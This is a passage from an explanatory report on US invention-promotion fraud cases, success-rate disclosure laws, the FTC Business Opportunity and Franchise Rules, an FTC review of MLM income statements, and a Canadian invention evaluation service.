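Many customers researched the firm online before paying and found only good reviews. One reason was that the firm asked for reviews and video testimonials at the start, before customers could judge the service. Another was that it frightened people who complained.

When one customer emailed a member of the advisory board to ask whether the firm was a fraud, Cooper replied that this was "probably going to be the most expensive email you ever sent" and introduced his lawyers. Another customer asked for a refund before the firm had done any work on her invention, and mentioned the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that collects complaints and rates companies. Cooper's lawyer wrote that her conduct was illegal. After she filed a complaint, a second lawyer told her that seeking a refund was extortion and that she could face up to two years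 in prison. Cooper also sent customers links to blog posts about his security staff, whom he described as former Israeli soldiers who would "knockout first and ask questions later".

The FTC alleged that from September 2016 the firm's contracts also forbade customers to disparage it. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017) argues that careful customers could not protect themselves because the information they were looking for was missing.

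The court treated these threats as an unfair practice, which Section 5 prohibits separately from deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Here the injury was the loss of truthful information. Customers could not avoid it because the firm had hidden that information, and the judge found no benefits.

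He also concluded that the threats and the false claims reinforced each other in a "positive feedback loop". Normally, a firm that deceives its customers gradually gets a bad reputation, which keeps new customers away. World Patent Marketing kept its reputation clean by silencing complaints, then advertised its ratings to sell more packages, which led to more complaints for it to suppress.

The complaints surfaced once the firm had lost control of its email. On 23 March 2017 Perlman wrote to the listed package buyers, telling them that he had closed the business, and by 5 April he had received more than 800 emails, most of them complaints. News of the closure must have prompted some buyers to write.

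### The 2018 judgment and industry ban

The case ended in May 2018, when the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida entered its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2018). The judgment was for $25,987,192, the firm's entire reported revenue, but most of that money was gone. According to the FTC's *Notice of Lodging Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2018), the defendants had spent about $9.9 million on payroll and only $442,000 on patent agents' fees.

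The defendants agreed to hand over $1,055,000: $78,670 from frozen bank accounts and $976,330 from Cooper. The remaining judgment of about $24.9 million was suspended, but the FTC could demand all of it if they had lied about their finances. In March 2020 the agency began sending 5,503 refunds of about $185 each (Top Class Actions, 2020). Together, the refunds were about 4% of what the firm had taken from customers.

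The order permanently bans Cooper and his companies from the invention promotion business. In any other business, they may not falsely suggest that a product is likely to bring financial gain, or use threats or contract clauses to suppress truthful criticism.

Davison had been allowed to continue operating if it published its record. The judge accepted Perlman's preliminary opinion that World Patent Marketing could not operate both lawfully and profitably. To make a disclosure like Davison's, the company would have had to tell every new customer that no previous customer had made any money.

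## The 1999 disclosure law and InventHelp's published success rates

Most US invention promoters must tell customers about their track record, even without a court order. Congress created this requirement in the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, which added section 297 to the part of the US Code that covers patents. The requirement took effect in January 2000.

### The five disclosures

Under the text in govinfo's *Title 35—Patents*, a promoter must give the customer five pieces of information in writing before they sign a contract:

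1. how many inventions it has evaluated for commercial potential in the past five years, with the number of positive and negative evaluations;
2. how many customers have signed contracts with it in the past five years, leaving out those who defaulted on their payments and those who bought trade show services, research, advertising or other "nonmarketing services";
3. how many customers it knows to have made a net financial profit as a direct result of its services;
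4. how many customers it knows to have received licence agreements as a direct result of its services;
5. the names and addresses of all the invention promotion companies with which it or its officers have been affiliated in the past ten years.

A customer can calculate the firm's favourable-verdict rate from the first item and estimate its customer success rate by dividing the third figure by the second. The list of past companies helps customers recognise a promoter who has closed one firm after complaints and opened another.

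### Who has to disclose

Under the Act, an invention promoter is anyone who offers or performs "invention promotion services" for a customer and advertises them in the mass media. Congress defined these services narrowly, as finding or trying to find a company to develop and market products that include the customer's invention. An AI assistant that only gives its opinion of an idea would not clearly meet this definition. A customer is any individual who signs a contract for the services, so an inventor who signs through a company may not be protected.

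The Act exempts government bodies, non-profit organisations, retailers, distributors and the parties to the sale of a business. It also exempts anyone who evaluates, licenses or sells a utility patent (the ordinary kind, which covers how an invention works) or a full application already filed for one. This presumably exempts patent brokers, but it also means that someone with only an idea has more protection than someone who has applied for a patent. A promoter could arguably avoid the duty to disclose by having customers file a full application first.

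Some firms argue that the Act's definition does not cover them. For Sale By Inventor coordinates patent work and sells 3D images, sales sheets and "exposure". Its *Disclosure* (2026) says the law applies to promoters who promise to find companies to develop and market a product, and that this is not its business. However, the Act also covers attempts to find a company, and a court might decide that selling exposure is such an attempt.

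For Sale By Inventor once published figures anyway. It reported that people had submitted about 60,000 ideas over five years, and that 3,974 of those people had bought research. Just over half of the buyers received a positive opinion, and 53 clients obtained licences. By March 2026 the firm was giving its results only by email to "serious prospects", so that the results could be read in context "instead of being distorted by search engines or AI".

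### Damages and the complaint register

Congress left enforcement of section 297 mainly to customers. A customer who suffers a loss because of a material false statement, an omission or a missing disclosure can sue the firm or its officers, directors or partners. The customer can claim the actual loss or choose statutory damages of up to $5,000, plus reasonable costs and lawyers' fees. If the firm meant to deceive the customer, the court can award up to three times the damages, so someone who lost $12,000 could receive up to $36,000.

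When deciding whether to increase the damages, the court considers earlier complaints that led to sanctions against the promoter. To inform that decision and warn the public, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) must publish the complaints it receives about promoters and any replies, but it does not investigate the complaints. According to USPTO's *Invention promoter and promotion firm complaints*, a firm has 30 days to respond, and the office removes each complaint three years after publishing it.

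USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) reports "only a few complaints each year" to the register and estimates 12 a year in future. The register lists complaints against only two firms, Davison and a Florida company called My Product Today. InventHelp, a much-advertised Pittsburgh promoter that signs more than a thousand clients a year, is not listed, but with so few complaints overall, its absence is very weak evidence that its clients are satisfied.

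The register includes two complaints against Davison from 2026. In April, Pham wrote in *Complaint Regarding Invention Promoter* that he had paid the firm about $15,450 and had seen no proof that anyone had tried to license his invention. He added that staff had made many of their promises by telephone. In *Reply to complaint of Lanh Pham*, Davison's patent counsel, DeMay (2026), admitted that because of a "miscommunication", staff had never passed the project to the licensing department. Davison apologised, offered to finish the work with some free extras, and later offered a partial refund, but Pham wanted all his money back.

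The sums can be much larger. Ocampo (2024), in *Complaint Regarding Invention Promoter*, reported paying My Product Today $109,298 to start producing an exercise device, using a loan against the family home. More than a year later, he had received only rudimentary drawings and a low-quality video. This is only the customer's account.

### What the figures can leave out

A promoter can follow the wording of the Act and still make its apparent success rate higher by leaving some customers out of the client count. The count may omit people who bought only research, who were a large group at Davison. It also omits people who defaulted, and customers who decide the service is worthless are probably among the most likely to stop paying.

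Congress also limited the count of customers to five years but set no time limit for profits and licences. Section 297 therefore allows the mismatch in Davison's 2002 disclosure, which compared about twelve years of successes with five years of clients.

Only profits "known" to the promoter count. This can make a firm look worse than it is, because some inventors may never report their success. But it also gives the firm little reason to find out how its clients fared. For Sale By Inventor says it has no complete profit data because it does not require clients to report their long-term results.

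The Act does not define "net financial profit", so it is unclear which costs the firm should subtract. InventHelp counts clients who have received more money than they paid for its services. If a client paid InventHelp $10,000 and an independent patent attorney $5,000, and then earned $11,000 in royalties, she would count as a success despite losing $4,000.

The law's most important gap for a comparison with AI is that a promoter that evaluates no inventions has no positive or negative evaluations to report. InventHelp's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the company does not evaluate inventions because its view of an idea's market potential would be just an opinion, and the only opinions that matter are those of companies that may review the invention. This position is reasonable and more honest than a fake review board. But a salesperson can still praise an idea in conversation without the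 firm having a formal evaluation to count.

### The stricter laws of Minnesota and North Dakota

Some states had similar laws before Congress acted. Davison's 1996 letter to a Minnesota customer, for example, was a disclosure under state law. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Invention Services* sets out the state's current rules, which cover any firm that develops or promotes an invention so that the customer can patent, license, sell or manufacture it. The definition of an invention includes a mere concept. A firm that prepares patents and presentations would find it harder to argue that this law does not apply.

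The North Dakota statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, uses much of the same wording.

| | Federal law | Minnesota | North Dakota |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the firm must disclose | Before the contract | In the first written message or at the first meeting | In the first written message or at the first meeting, whichever is earlier |
| Fees | No figure required | Median fee over the past six months | Median fee over the past six months |
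| Customers counted | Past five years, with exclusions | All, except those from the last 30 days | All, except those from the last 30 days |
| Measure of success | Known net profits and known licences | Customers who received more than they paid the firm | Customers who received more than they paid the firm |

The states use the same period for customers and successes, so a customer can divide the number of successes by the number of customers. They also make it easier to compare results with cost. If the median customer has paid $10,000 and almost nobody has earned more than they paid, a new customer can see roughly how much they are likely to lose.

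Minnesota also lets customers cancel the contract if the firm fails to make the required disclosures. Even after a proper disclosure, customers have three business days to cancel for any reason. Before selling anything in the state, the firm must post a bond of $50,000 or 10% of its annual income from invention services, whichever is larger, and customers can claim against this bond. A firm with Davison's 2004 revenue of $18 million would need a bond of about $1.8 million. Davison and Western Invention Submission Corporation, an InventHelp affiliate, are among the three firms that have filed one.

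North Dakota requires an invention promotion firm that evaluates ideas to disclose the percentage of evaluated inventions it has successfully marketed or licensed. A firm that does not evaluate ideas must tell the customer that going ahead without an evaluation involves considerable risk, and recommend getting one elsewhere. If an owner of the firm holds more than 10% of another promoter, the firm must also disclose that promoter's customer numbers and success record.

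Every North Dakota disclosure must also state that no more than 2% of inventions, and probably less than 1%, are successfully developed and promoted, and must advise customers not to rely only on the promoter's opinion. The advice is useful, but the percentage is a general warning, like those that failed in the Davison and World Patent Marketing cases.

### InventHelp's figures

InventHelp has published its results for several periods. The percentages below are calculated from the client numbers.

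| Clients signed in | Clients | Received a licence | Received more than they paid | Share who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 5,336 | – | 27 | 0.51%, or 1 in 198 |
| 2015–2017 | 6,564 | 166 | 49 | 0.75%, or 1 in 134 |
| 2022–2024 | 3,507 | 113 | 5 | 0.14%, or 1 in 701 |

InventHelp published the latest figures in a press release of 14 February 2025, *Inspired Home Show 2025 New Product Showcase to Feature MixAid*. Westfair Online, a New York business news site, took the 2015–2017 figures from InventHelp's website. For the earliest period, Startups Nations' *InventHelp and Robert Susa, a $3 Million Settlement and Decades of Complaints* gives a rate of 0.5%, which matches 27 of 5,336 clients.

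The share of clients who made a profit fell sharply after 2017. At the 2015–2017 rate, about 26 of the latest 3,507 clients would have made a profit, but only five did, a difference too large to be chance. Some people who signed late in 2024 had only weeks to earn anything before the press release, and a few may still make a profit. But this explains little of the fall, because the 2015–2017 figures were just as recent when Westfair Online reported them.

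The share of clients with licences rose slightly over the same period, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Assuming that only licence holders earned more than they paid in fees, about 30% of those in the earlier group did so, compared with 4% in the later group. Fees may have risen, or the licences may have brought in less. The number of licences, which federal law requires firms to disclose, is therefore a poor guide to whether clients make money.

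The figures cover only clients who signed InventHelp's Submission Agreements. The company also sold a "BIP Agreement", and the figures apparently exclude people who bought only that. Including them would lower the success rate further unless they did much better than the rest.

### The lawsuits against InventHelp

In January 2018 two inventors sued InventHelp and several other companies in New York, seeking $36 million in damages on behalf of a class of customers. One of the inventors, Ronese Brooks, had an idea for glasses with detachable arms. According to Westfair Online, she alleged that a representative of a company called Invents said the idea was worth "billions", then left the room to conduct a "feasibility study". She said he returned with a score of 93% and told her he had seen only one other product score above 90% in all his years there.

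Brooks said she asked for time to have a lawyer read the $10,000 contract and was told she would lose a $1,050 discount. She signed and paid $8,950. She later found similar products already on sale. The other plaintiff, Julie Zanotti, said Invents had promised her an interest-free loan for its $7,950 fee, but the loan she received had 18% annual interest.

These are allegations, and the claim that Invents was an affiliate of InventHelp comes from the plaintiffs' complaint. If they are accurate, Brooks received a very favourable assessment from a business linked to a firm that says it does not evaluate inventions. InventHelp's published figures would not have included that assessment.

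Three more class actions followed in federal court in Pennsylvania between 2018 and 2020. Harroff reported in August 2022, in *InventHelp Inks $3M Deal To End Inventors' Fraud Claims*, that the company and its affiliates had agreed to settle for $3 million. According to Top Class Actions, the plaintiffs mainly alleged that InventHelp had no reasonable system for removing defunct businesses from its database or for matching inventions with the companies most likely to want them, and that it had not made the disclosures required by the 1999 Act. InventHelp denied wrongdoing.

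The settlement covered US customers who bought services between January 2014 and June 2021. Each could claim up to $250 in cash, about 2.5% of a $10,000 package. Some of those who still owed money could also choose between an $800 credit and services valued at $3,000 in the settlement. These services included more of the promotion whose quality the plaintiffs had sued over, such as a place in InventHelp's virtual display at a trade show and in a catalogue it would send to about 50 companies.

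### Davison's figures after 2006

After its 2008 settlement with the FTC, Davison had to publish its record on its website. The available figures are copies made by other people, so they are less reliable than InventHelp's.

IPWatchdog's *Invention Services* quotes a total of 50,343 Davison clients for 2005 to 2010. Davison reported that 17 clients had come out ahead over more than 20 years. Even if all 17 had done so in that shorter period, they would have been only one client in 2,961. A customer quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *Davison Reviews* later copied a five-year total of 61,425 clients, of whom 31, or one in 1,981, had made a net profit. The comment mentions a 26-year record, which suggests a date of about 2015, since the firm began selling to inventors in 1989. An undated article, Predictable Designs' *How to Not Get Ripped Off Bringing Your Invention to Market*, reports 15 successes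 in five years but does not give the number of clients.

Davison's success rate looks much worse than InventHelp's, but the two firms probably count different people. The court had made Davison include customers who bought only its first research package. In early 2005, for every 100 people who bought that package, about 21 bought the second, which was the main service, in full. If that proportion held until 2010, about 10,600 of the 50,343 clients bought the main service, and 17 successes among them would be a rate of 0.16%, close to InventHelp's latest rate of 0.14%. This rough estimate suggests that much of the apparent difference comes from the method of counting, which customers could not learn by comparing the published rates.

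### Why people still buy

Federal law lets a promoter withhold its record until just before the customer signs a contract. By then the customer may have talked to a friendly salesperson for weeks and paid hundreds of dollars for a first report. This is presumably why Minnesota and North Dakota require disclosure at first contact. The judge in the Davison case required a pause in sales calls after the disclosure.

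Earlier disclosure is not always enough. Davison's *Reply to complaint of Deva Romero* (2026) responds to another customer on the USPTO's register. Davison says Romero acknowledged reading two documents about its services and fees when she submitted her idea in August 2020, and that it also gives people its historical success rates. She bought the research package and then a product development contract. Davison presented her idea to 42 companies, and none was interested.

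Her case may have more to do with how inventors see their own ideas. Gene Quinn, the lawyer who wrote IPWatchdog's article, has often asked inventors at his talks what they would do if only one invention in 3,000 succeeded. Most tell him they would be "utterly convinced" that theirs would be the one. The question was informal, and the people answering had chosen to attend a talk and were not about to spend thousands of dollars. Still, one in 3,000 is almost exactly the rate he had calculated for Davison.

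This belief changes how much a success must bring in to justify the price. Startups Nations puts the price of a typical InventHelp package at $10,000 to $16,000. If the chance of success is one in 701 and everyone else gets nothing back, a $10,000 package breaks even on average only if a success brings in about $7 million. A customer who thinks their own chance is one in ten needs a success to bring in only $100,000. That customer may have read and believed the published figures, but thinks they describe other people's ideas.

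Davison's lawyer made a similar point in the reply to Romero, writing that disappointed clients rely on "a mistaken belief that their product ideas were special". In 2006 the judge had traced that belief to Davison's own praise. The firm knows that many customers hold this belief despite the published success rates, whether or not its staff still encourage it.

Salespeople can also contradict the published figures. The FTC warns inventors that what a salesperson tells them is often very different from what is in the contract. If Brooks's account is true, she had a 93% score for her own idea to compare with any published success rate.

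Success stories have the same effect in print. In September 2025 InventHelp announced that MixAid, an insert that keeps mixing bowls clean, had earned $150,000 in sales and had sold out on Amazon in three days. InventHelp ended the press release with its 2022–2024 figures and a warning that most clients' inventions are not licensed, manufactured or sold on Amazon, then added that this one was "a financial gain". On its page *As seen on the History Channel*, Davison says that its services typically do not lead to a licence, sales or profit. The same page includes press quotations that praise the firm, one of which invokes Henry Ford, Thomas Edison and Walt Disney.

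### How many people the figures deter

Disclosure may still have protected many people. The published totals include only those who signed, and nobody counts the inventors who read that five of 3,507 clients had made a net profit and decided not to sign. The Minnesota woman who stopped after paying Davison $790 may have been one of many. Disclosure can also help people who do not read it, because journalists and lawyers use the figures to warn others and bring lawsuits.

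Client numbers provide some indirect evidence, but the two firms' numbers moved in opposite directions. InventHelp's fell 47%, from about 2,200 new clients a year in 2015–2017 to about 1,200 a year in 2022–2024. The published success rate may have contributed, but so may the lawsuits, the pandemic and cheaper ways to develop and sell a product online. InventHelp had also signed 23% more clients in 2015–2017 than in 2007–2009, even though its published record was still very poor.

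Davison's business seems to have grown after the FTC made it publish its success rate in bold. In early 2005 the firm was selling its first package to about 8,700 people a year. The total quoted by IPWatchdog implies between 8,400 and 10,100 clients a year, depending on whether "2005 to 2010" means five years or six, and the later total implies about 12,300. This is the strongest evidence that a very low published rate does not by itself drive customers away, although the firm may have advertised more or received more ideas in those years.

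Advent Product Development had an even lower rate. According to BPM Legal's *Invention Marketing Companies*, Advent disclosed during a lawsuit that none of the 2,452 customers who signed with it between October 1998 and December 2004 had made more than they paid. It is not clear that those customers saw the figure before signing, so the case does not establish that disclosure has little effect.

A better test would measure the share of people who buy after receiving an offer, because this does not depend on how many ideas a firm attracts. In early 2005, 16.6% of people offered Davison's first package bought it. The court-ordered statement must give the number of offers and the number of buyers, so a researcher with copies from later years could calculate whether that share fell once the success rate appeared in bold.

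## The Business Opportunity Rule: success rates behind earnings claims

Section 297 requires invention promoters to disclose their record regardless of what they tell customers. The FTC's Business Opportunity Rule, which covers firms that sell people a business to run, requires a success rate only from sellers who make an earnings claim. An earnings claim is a statement or suggestion of how much money a venture or business offer will bring in. A seller who advertises earnings of $6,000 a year must also state how many of its buyers have earned that much.

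The FTC first regulated franchises and business opportunities together in 1978, after finding widespread deception in both. It gave them separate rules in 2007, and the current Business Opportunity Rule took effect in March 2012.

### Which sellers the rule covers

The FTC's *Business Opportunity Rule* (2023) applies to a seller who invites someone to start a new business, requires a payment, and promises, openly or by implication, to do at least one of three things: provide locations for equipment such as vending machines, provide outlets or customers, or buy back what the buyer produces. Internet outlets count, so the rule can cover a firm that sells ready-made online shops.

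General advice about business development and training does not count as providing customers. A coach who charges $10,000 for lessons on running a business may therefore fall outside the rule, even if they promise a large income. The rule may also not cover invention promoters, because an inventor who hopes to license an idea for royalties is not clearly starting a business.

### The one-page disclosure and the seven-day wait

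The seller must give the buyer a one-page form at least seven calendar days before the buyer signs a contract or pays anything. The form includes:

- the names of the seller and the salesperson;
- whether the seller, its affiliates or its managers have faced legal action over fraud or deceptive practices in the past ten years;
- whether the seller offers refunds or cancellation;
- whether the seller has made an earnings claim;
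- contact details for earlier buyers.

The seller must list as references everyone who bought in the past three years, or at least the ten who live nearest to the new buyer, so it cannot choose only satisfied customers. If the seller presents someone as a successful buyer, it must disclose any payment to that person and any other relationship with them.

The rule also prevents some tactics that invention promoters used. Davison put its success figures in a contract paragraph about notices, but a business opportunity seller must use the FTC's standard form and may not add anything to it. Salespeople may not contradict the form, and the seller may not ask buyers to agree that they are not relying on it. However, salespeople may keep calling during the seven days, whereas the court order against Davison barred the firm from initiating contact for three business days.

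### What a seller must state and prove

The Rule defines earnings claims broadly, to include a promise that buyers will "earn enough to buy a Porsche" and any chart or calculation that shows possible results. An AI assistant's income forecast can look much the same, although the assistant's developer is not selling the business.

A seller who makes an earnings claim must have a reasonable basis and written proof for it when making the claim, and must show the proof to the buyer or the FTC on request. The seller must also give the buyer a separate earnings claim statement with the claim, the dates when earlier buyers achieved those earnings, and the number and percentage of buyers who earned at least that much. If those buyers differed from new ones in some important way, such as where they lived, the statement must explain how. In an advertisement, the dates and the success rate must appear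 right next to the claim.

The percentage covers everyone who bought before the end of the stated period. Unlike a promoter under section 297, the seller cannot leave out customers who stopped paying or compare many years of successes with a few years of customers. This method can understate the success rate of a fast-growing business, because someone who bought a week before the period ended has had almost no time to earn anything.

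Industry statistics can also mislead buyers, for example when a seller quotes the income of established vending machine operators to beginners. According to the FTC's guide for sellers, a seller who uses such figures needs written proof that its own buyers have done at least as well.

A seller can avoid these requirements by making no earnings claim and ticking "no" on the form. Its buyers then receive a list of people to call but no success rate. The rule also allows claims about sales or income before expenses, so the required percentage may include people who lost money.

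### A worked example

Suppose a seller has sold 200 people an online shop for $3,000 each. All the figures in this example are invented. In the following year, the buyers' income before expenses was:

| Buyers | Income of each buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $0 | $0 |
| 80 | $500 | $40,000 |
| 30 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| 8 | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| 2 | $345,000 | $690,000 |
| **200** | | **$1,200,000** |

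The seller can truthfully advertise, "Our shop owners earn an average of $6,000 a year." But the median, the income of the owner in the middle, is only $500. The average is so much higher because two owners earned more than half of all the money.

The seller can raise the average further by counting only people who earned something, or only "active" owners, defined here as those who earned at least $1,000.

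| Who is counted | People | Average | Median | Share who earned at least $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 200 | $6,000 | $500 | 5% |
| Buyers with any income | 120 | $10,000 | $500 | 8.3% |
| "Active" owners | 40 | $29,000 | $5,000 | 25% |

Under the Business Opportunity Rule, the seller would have to disclose the same 5% success rate in its earnings claim statement whether it advertised average earnings of $6,000, $10,000 or $29,000. Ten of the 200 buyers earned at least $29,000, and the other 190 each earned less than $6,000.

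The rule gives less protection if the seller advertises income of $5,000 a year. Forty of the 200 buyers reached that figure, so the seller could correctly report 20%. But if each of the 40 also spent $2,500 on advertising and software, their costs came to $5,500. Thirty of them then lost $500 in their first year, and only the other 10, or 5% of all buyers, came out ahead.

### Franchises

A franchise is a business that sells goods or services under the franchisor's trademark, with substantial control or help from the franchisor. The FTC's Franchise Rule covers most franchises, and the Business Opportunity Rule generally exempts them. Franchisors must give buyers a long disclosure document, but they can choose whether to include sales or profit figures, which go in Item 19.

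If a franchisor includes such figures, it needs a reasonable basis and written proof. It must say whether the figures are past results or a forecast, and warn buyers that their results may differ. For past results, the franchisor must also disclose which outlets it measured and the number and percentage of them that reached the stated figure.

Franchisors can report on only some of their outlets, a group comparable to the 40 "active" owners in the example, if they say so. Buyers can look for signs of failure elsewhere in the document, in a table showing how many outlets opened, closed or lost their contracts each year.

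A franchisor that leaves Item 19 empty generally cannot give buyers financial figures by other means before they sign. The main exception is the results of an existing outlet the buyer wants to purchase. Caron, Schnell and Schott (2022), in *Item 19 in a New World*, estimated that between half and two-thirds of franchisors included performance figures. They warned that a franchisor without them may be at a competitive disadvantage, since most buyers want to know how much they could make. Competition can therefore encourage disclosure, but franchisors with the worst results have the most reason not to disclose them.

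The FTC still brings cases under the Franchise Rule. Newsroom America's *Spray Foam Genie to Pay $125,000 and Let Franchisees Rescind Contracts* (2026) reports that a franchisor accused of deception agreed in December 2026 to pay $125,000 and let its franchisees cancel their contracts without penalty. A court still has to approve the settlement.

### How 70 income statements misled readers

Multi-level marketing companies (MLMs) sell through a network of participants, who can earn commissions on their own sales and on those of the people they recruit. The FTC wrote the Business Opportunity Rule so that it would not apply broadly to MLMs. Some MLMs publish income statements anyway and encourage participants to use them when recruiting. The companies generally decide what to include in these statements.

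In *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements* (2024), Hudson, Dickey and colleagues at the FTC reviewed 70 of these statements and found that the main problems were common.

| What the MLM did | Statements out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Left out everyone who received no commission or similar income | 29 |
| Left out people it considered "inactive" or similar | 24 |
| Gave no income figures that subtracted all expenses | 70 |
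| Divided participants only by rank | 44 |
| Linked income to effort, skill or similar qualities | 64 |

Only 11 statements clearly included all participants in their main income figures. One statement gave an average income of $1,434 for active consultants and, in less prominent text, $834 for everyone. If inactive consultants earned nothing, 58% of consultants were active ($834 ÷ $1,434), and the higher average left out the other 42%.

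The definition of "active" varied widely. Some MLMs required only a purchase in the past year, while one required participants to have recruited someone and received a commission. Fifteen of the 39 statements that used the word did not define it.

Expenses can turn a small income into a loss. One MLM charged $19.95 a month, or about $239 a year, and stated that almost 79% of its participants received no commissions or bonuses. Those participants lost money, even before paying for stock or advertising, unless they made at least $239 from selling products to customers.

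Tables arranged by rank draw attention to the few people with high incomes. In one statement, 92% of participants were in the lowest rank and earned about $42 on average. The other nine rows covered the remaining 8%. Participants in the top rank averaged more than $1 million, but fewer than one in 10,000 participants reached it. The average across all ranks works out to roughly $500 to $600, at least twelve times the average for the lowest rank.

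Some companies also chose misleading time periods. At least eight calculated monthly or annual income using only the periods in which a participant was paid. One multiplied weekly payments by 4.33 to get a monthly figure, so a participant paid $100 once in a month appeared to have earned $433.

At least 63 statements warned that the income shown was not necessarily typical or guaranteed, usually less prominently than the income itself. Like the warnings in the invention promotion cases, these warnings left out the useful fact of how many people had earned very little. The emphasis on effort could make a poor record seem encouraging, because readers who plan to work hard may assume that the low earners did not.

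For 27 MLMs, Hudson and colleagues could calculate the share of participants who received no payments from the company. That share ranged from 3.6% to 90%, and was above half at 17 of them. For 33 MLMs, they could estimate the share who received $1,000 or less in a year, and it was more than half at 32 of them.

These results may not represent the whole industry, because most of the more than 600 MLMs the staff knew of did not publish a statement. Many of the figures also leave out profits from selling products directly to customers.

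The industry's main defence is that many participants join only to buy products at a discount. The Direct Selling Association, a trade body, classified 7.9 million of the 14.6 million US participants in 2022 as such buyers. If that is right, counting them all as failed businesses would make the opportunity look worse than it is. But the companies did not explain how they knew that people without income had never tried to earn any. Counting only people who received a commission excludes those who tried to sell and failed, as well as those who joined for the discount.

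### Why a specific rule matters for refunds

Deceptive earnings claims are illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act whether or not a more specific rule applies, but a specific rule affects what the FTC can recover. For decades the FTC obtained most refunds through Section 13(b) of the Act, until the Supreme Court's 2021 *AMG Capital* decision limited that section to orders that stop illegal conduct.

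The FTC can still seek refunds and civil penalties from a seller who breaks the Business Opportunity Rule. Suppose one firm sells vending machines with promised locations, another sells business coaching, and both lie about how much their customers earn. The FTC can ask a court to stop both, but it has a much clearer legal basis for seeking refunds from the vending machine firm.

Faye and Zhang (2026), in *FTC Financial Deception Enforcement and Rulemaking Post-AMG Capital*, describe other routes for FTC enforcement, including laws on telemarketing and online subscriptions, and joint cases with states. The FTC and Nevada sued IM Mastery Academy, which sold financial training through an MLM, and the FTC reached proposed settlements of more than $900 million with individual defendants. Amway, one of the largest MLMs, settled with the FTC and Washington state, according to Claims Journal's *Amway,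 Affiliates Paying $225M to Settle US Claims They Deceived Recruits* (2026).

Even when the law clearly provides a way to recover money, consumers may not get full refunds. The FTC won a judgment of more than $52 million against DK Automation in a case that included violations of the Business Opportunity Rule, but the court suspended part of it because the defendants had limited ability to pay.

The FTC has also sued sellers who promised income from businesses run by AI. In March 2025 it accused Click Profit of promising large earnings from online shops and misrepresenting the AI that would help manage them. According to Faye and Zhang, the settlements included judgments of more than $20 million. The FTC treated the AI claims as ordinary deception because they made the promised income more believable. Click Profit was selling the business, so the case is closer to a traditional business opportunity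 scheme than to an assistant that praises a user's own plan.

### The proposals of January 2025

In January 2025 the FTC proposed extending the Business Opportunity Rule to business coaching and investment opportunities, and creating an Earnings Claim Rule for MLMs. Both changes would make it easier to recover money. The vote was 3–2 along party lines, according to the National Law Review.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that more regulation was unnecessary because people can find the truth online or ask someone who has tried a similar offer. The FTC replied in its *Business Opportunity Rule* proposal that the law does not make consumers responsible for uncovering deception. It also cited research showing that people keep hiring financial advisers with public records of repeated misconduct. Many of World Patent Marketing's customers did search online, but the firm had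 frightened others out of posting complaints.

Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposals, objected mainly to their timing, a week before a change of president. Bland (2025), in *Departed FTC Chair Proposed Sweeping New Earnings Claim Rule*, quotes him as saying that some "may be in the public interest", but that the decision belonged to the incoming administration. Ferguson later became chairman, and the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published on 14 August, still lists both proposals among its current rulemakings, without indicating whether the FTC will adopt them.

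If the FTC adopts the change to the Business Opportunity Rule, coaches will need written proof for their earnings claims and will face penalties for false ones. But they would be subject only to the rule's bans on misrepresentation and its proof and record-keeping requirements, and apparently would not have to provide the one-page form or the earnings claim statement. A coach who advertised a six-figure income would have to be able to support the claim, but might not have to tell buyers what percentage of earlier customers had earned that much.

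## A Canadian evaluation service and the forecasting of venture success

A published success rate shows how a firm's earlier customers fared, but not whether an inventor's own idea is better or worse than most. A subsidised Canadian service gave inventors an opinion on that question for a few hundred dollars, and told most of them to stop. Researchers later telephoned its former clients to find out what had happened to their inventions.

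The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, ran the service, the Inventor's Assistance Program. It began in 1976 with a method devised by Gerald Udell, the marketing expert who later gave evidence against Davison. By 2000 it had evaluated more than 13,000 ideas. Many clients had invented household or sports products. *Innovation Exit* (Åstebro and Simons, 2003) lists some that reached the market, including a milk container, a toilet tissue holder and a meat tenderness tester.

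### How the Centre graded an idea

*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes the procedure. The inventor filled in a questionnaire and sent any sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, usually an engineer, then searched databases and the Centre's library of past reviews for similar ideas. Analysts avoided talking to the inventor so they could give an outsider's view.

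The analyst rated the idea on 37 criteria, such as whether it would work, whether it was better than existing products, what it would cost to make, whether a patent could protect it and how soon it would repay the investment. Each rating was "very good", "moderate" or "a critical flaw". The analyst then chose an overall grade from A to E by judgement, without a formula. One critical flaw was usually enough for a D or an E. Colleagues questioned the analyst at a meeting before agreeing on the final grade, and the whole review took five to seven hours.

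Grades D and E meant "stop", and A, B and C meant "go", although a C also meant that the inventor should expect modest returns and limit the effort.

### Why the Centre could afford to say "stop"

Cummer (1998), who was the Centre's chief executive, reports in *Commercializing Inventions* that the fee had risen over the years from 50 to 345 Canadian dollars. An evaluation cost the Centre about $750, and a federal grant covered the difference. Clients paid the same fee whatever grade they received, and contact usually ended when the Centre delivered its report. The Centre lost nothing by giving an invention a low grade, because it had no $10,000 package to sell to clients who received a high one.

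The Centre did have other interests, since it needed to justify its grant and Cummer measured the Centre's value partly by the sales and jobs that clients' inventions created. But he also counted the money and time that inventors saved by dropping a bad idea, so the Centre could present either verdict as a success.

Åstebro and Koehler suggest that the risk of losing customers also discouraged the Centre from giving biased advice. This is doubtful, since the promoter Davison kept finding customers for decades. The Centre's flat fee and grant seem to explain its candour better.

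The Centre also became stricter with experience. It encouraged 30% to 35% of clients in its early years, about 25% around 1990 and 15% by 1998. Cummer attributes the higher early rates to staff who were still learning and tended to err on the positive side. Davison, by contrast, became less selective about its second package after the FTC sued.

### How many inventions reached the market

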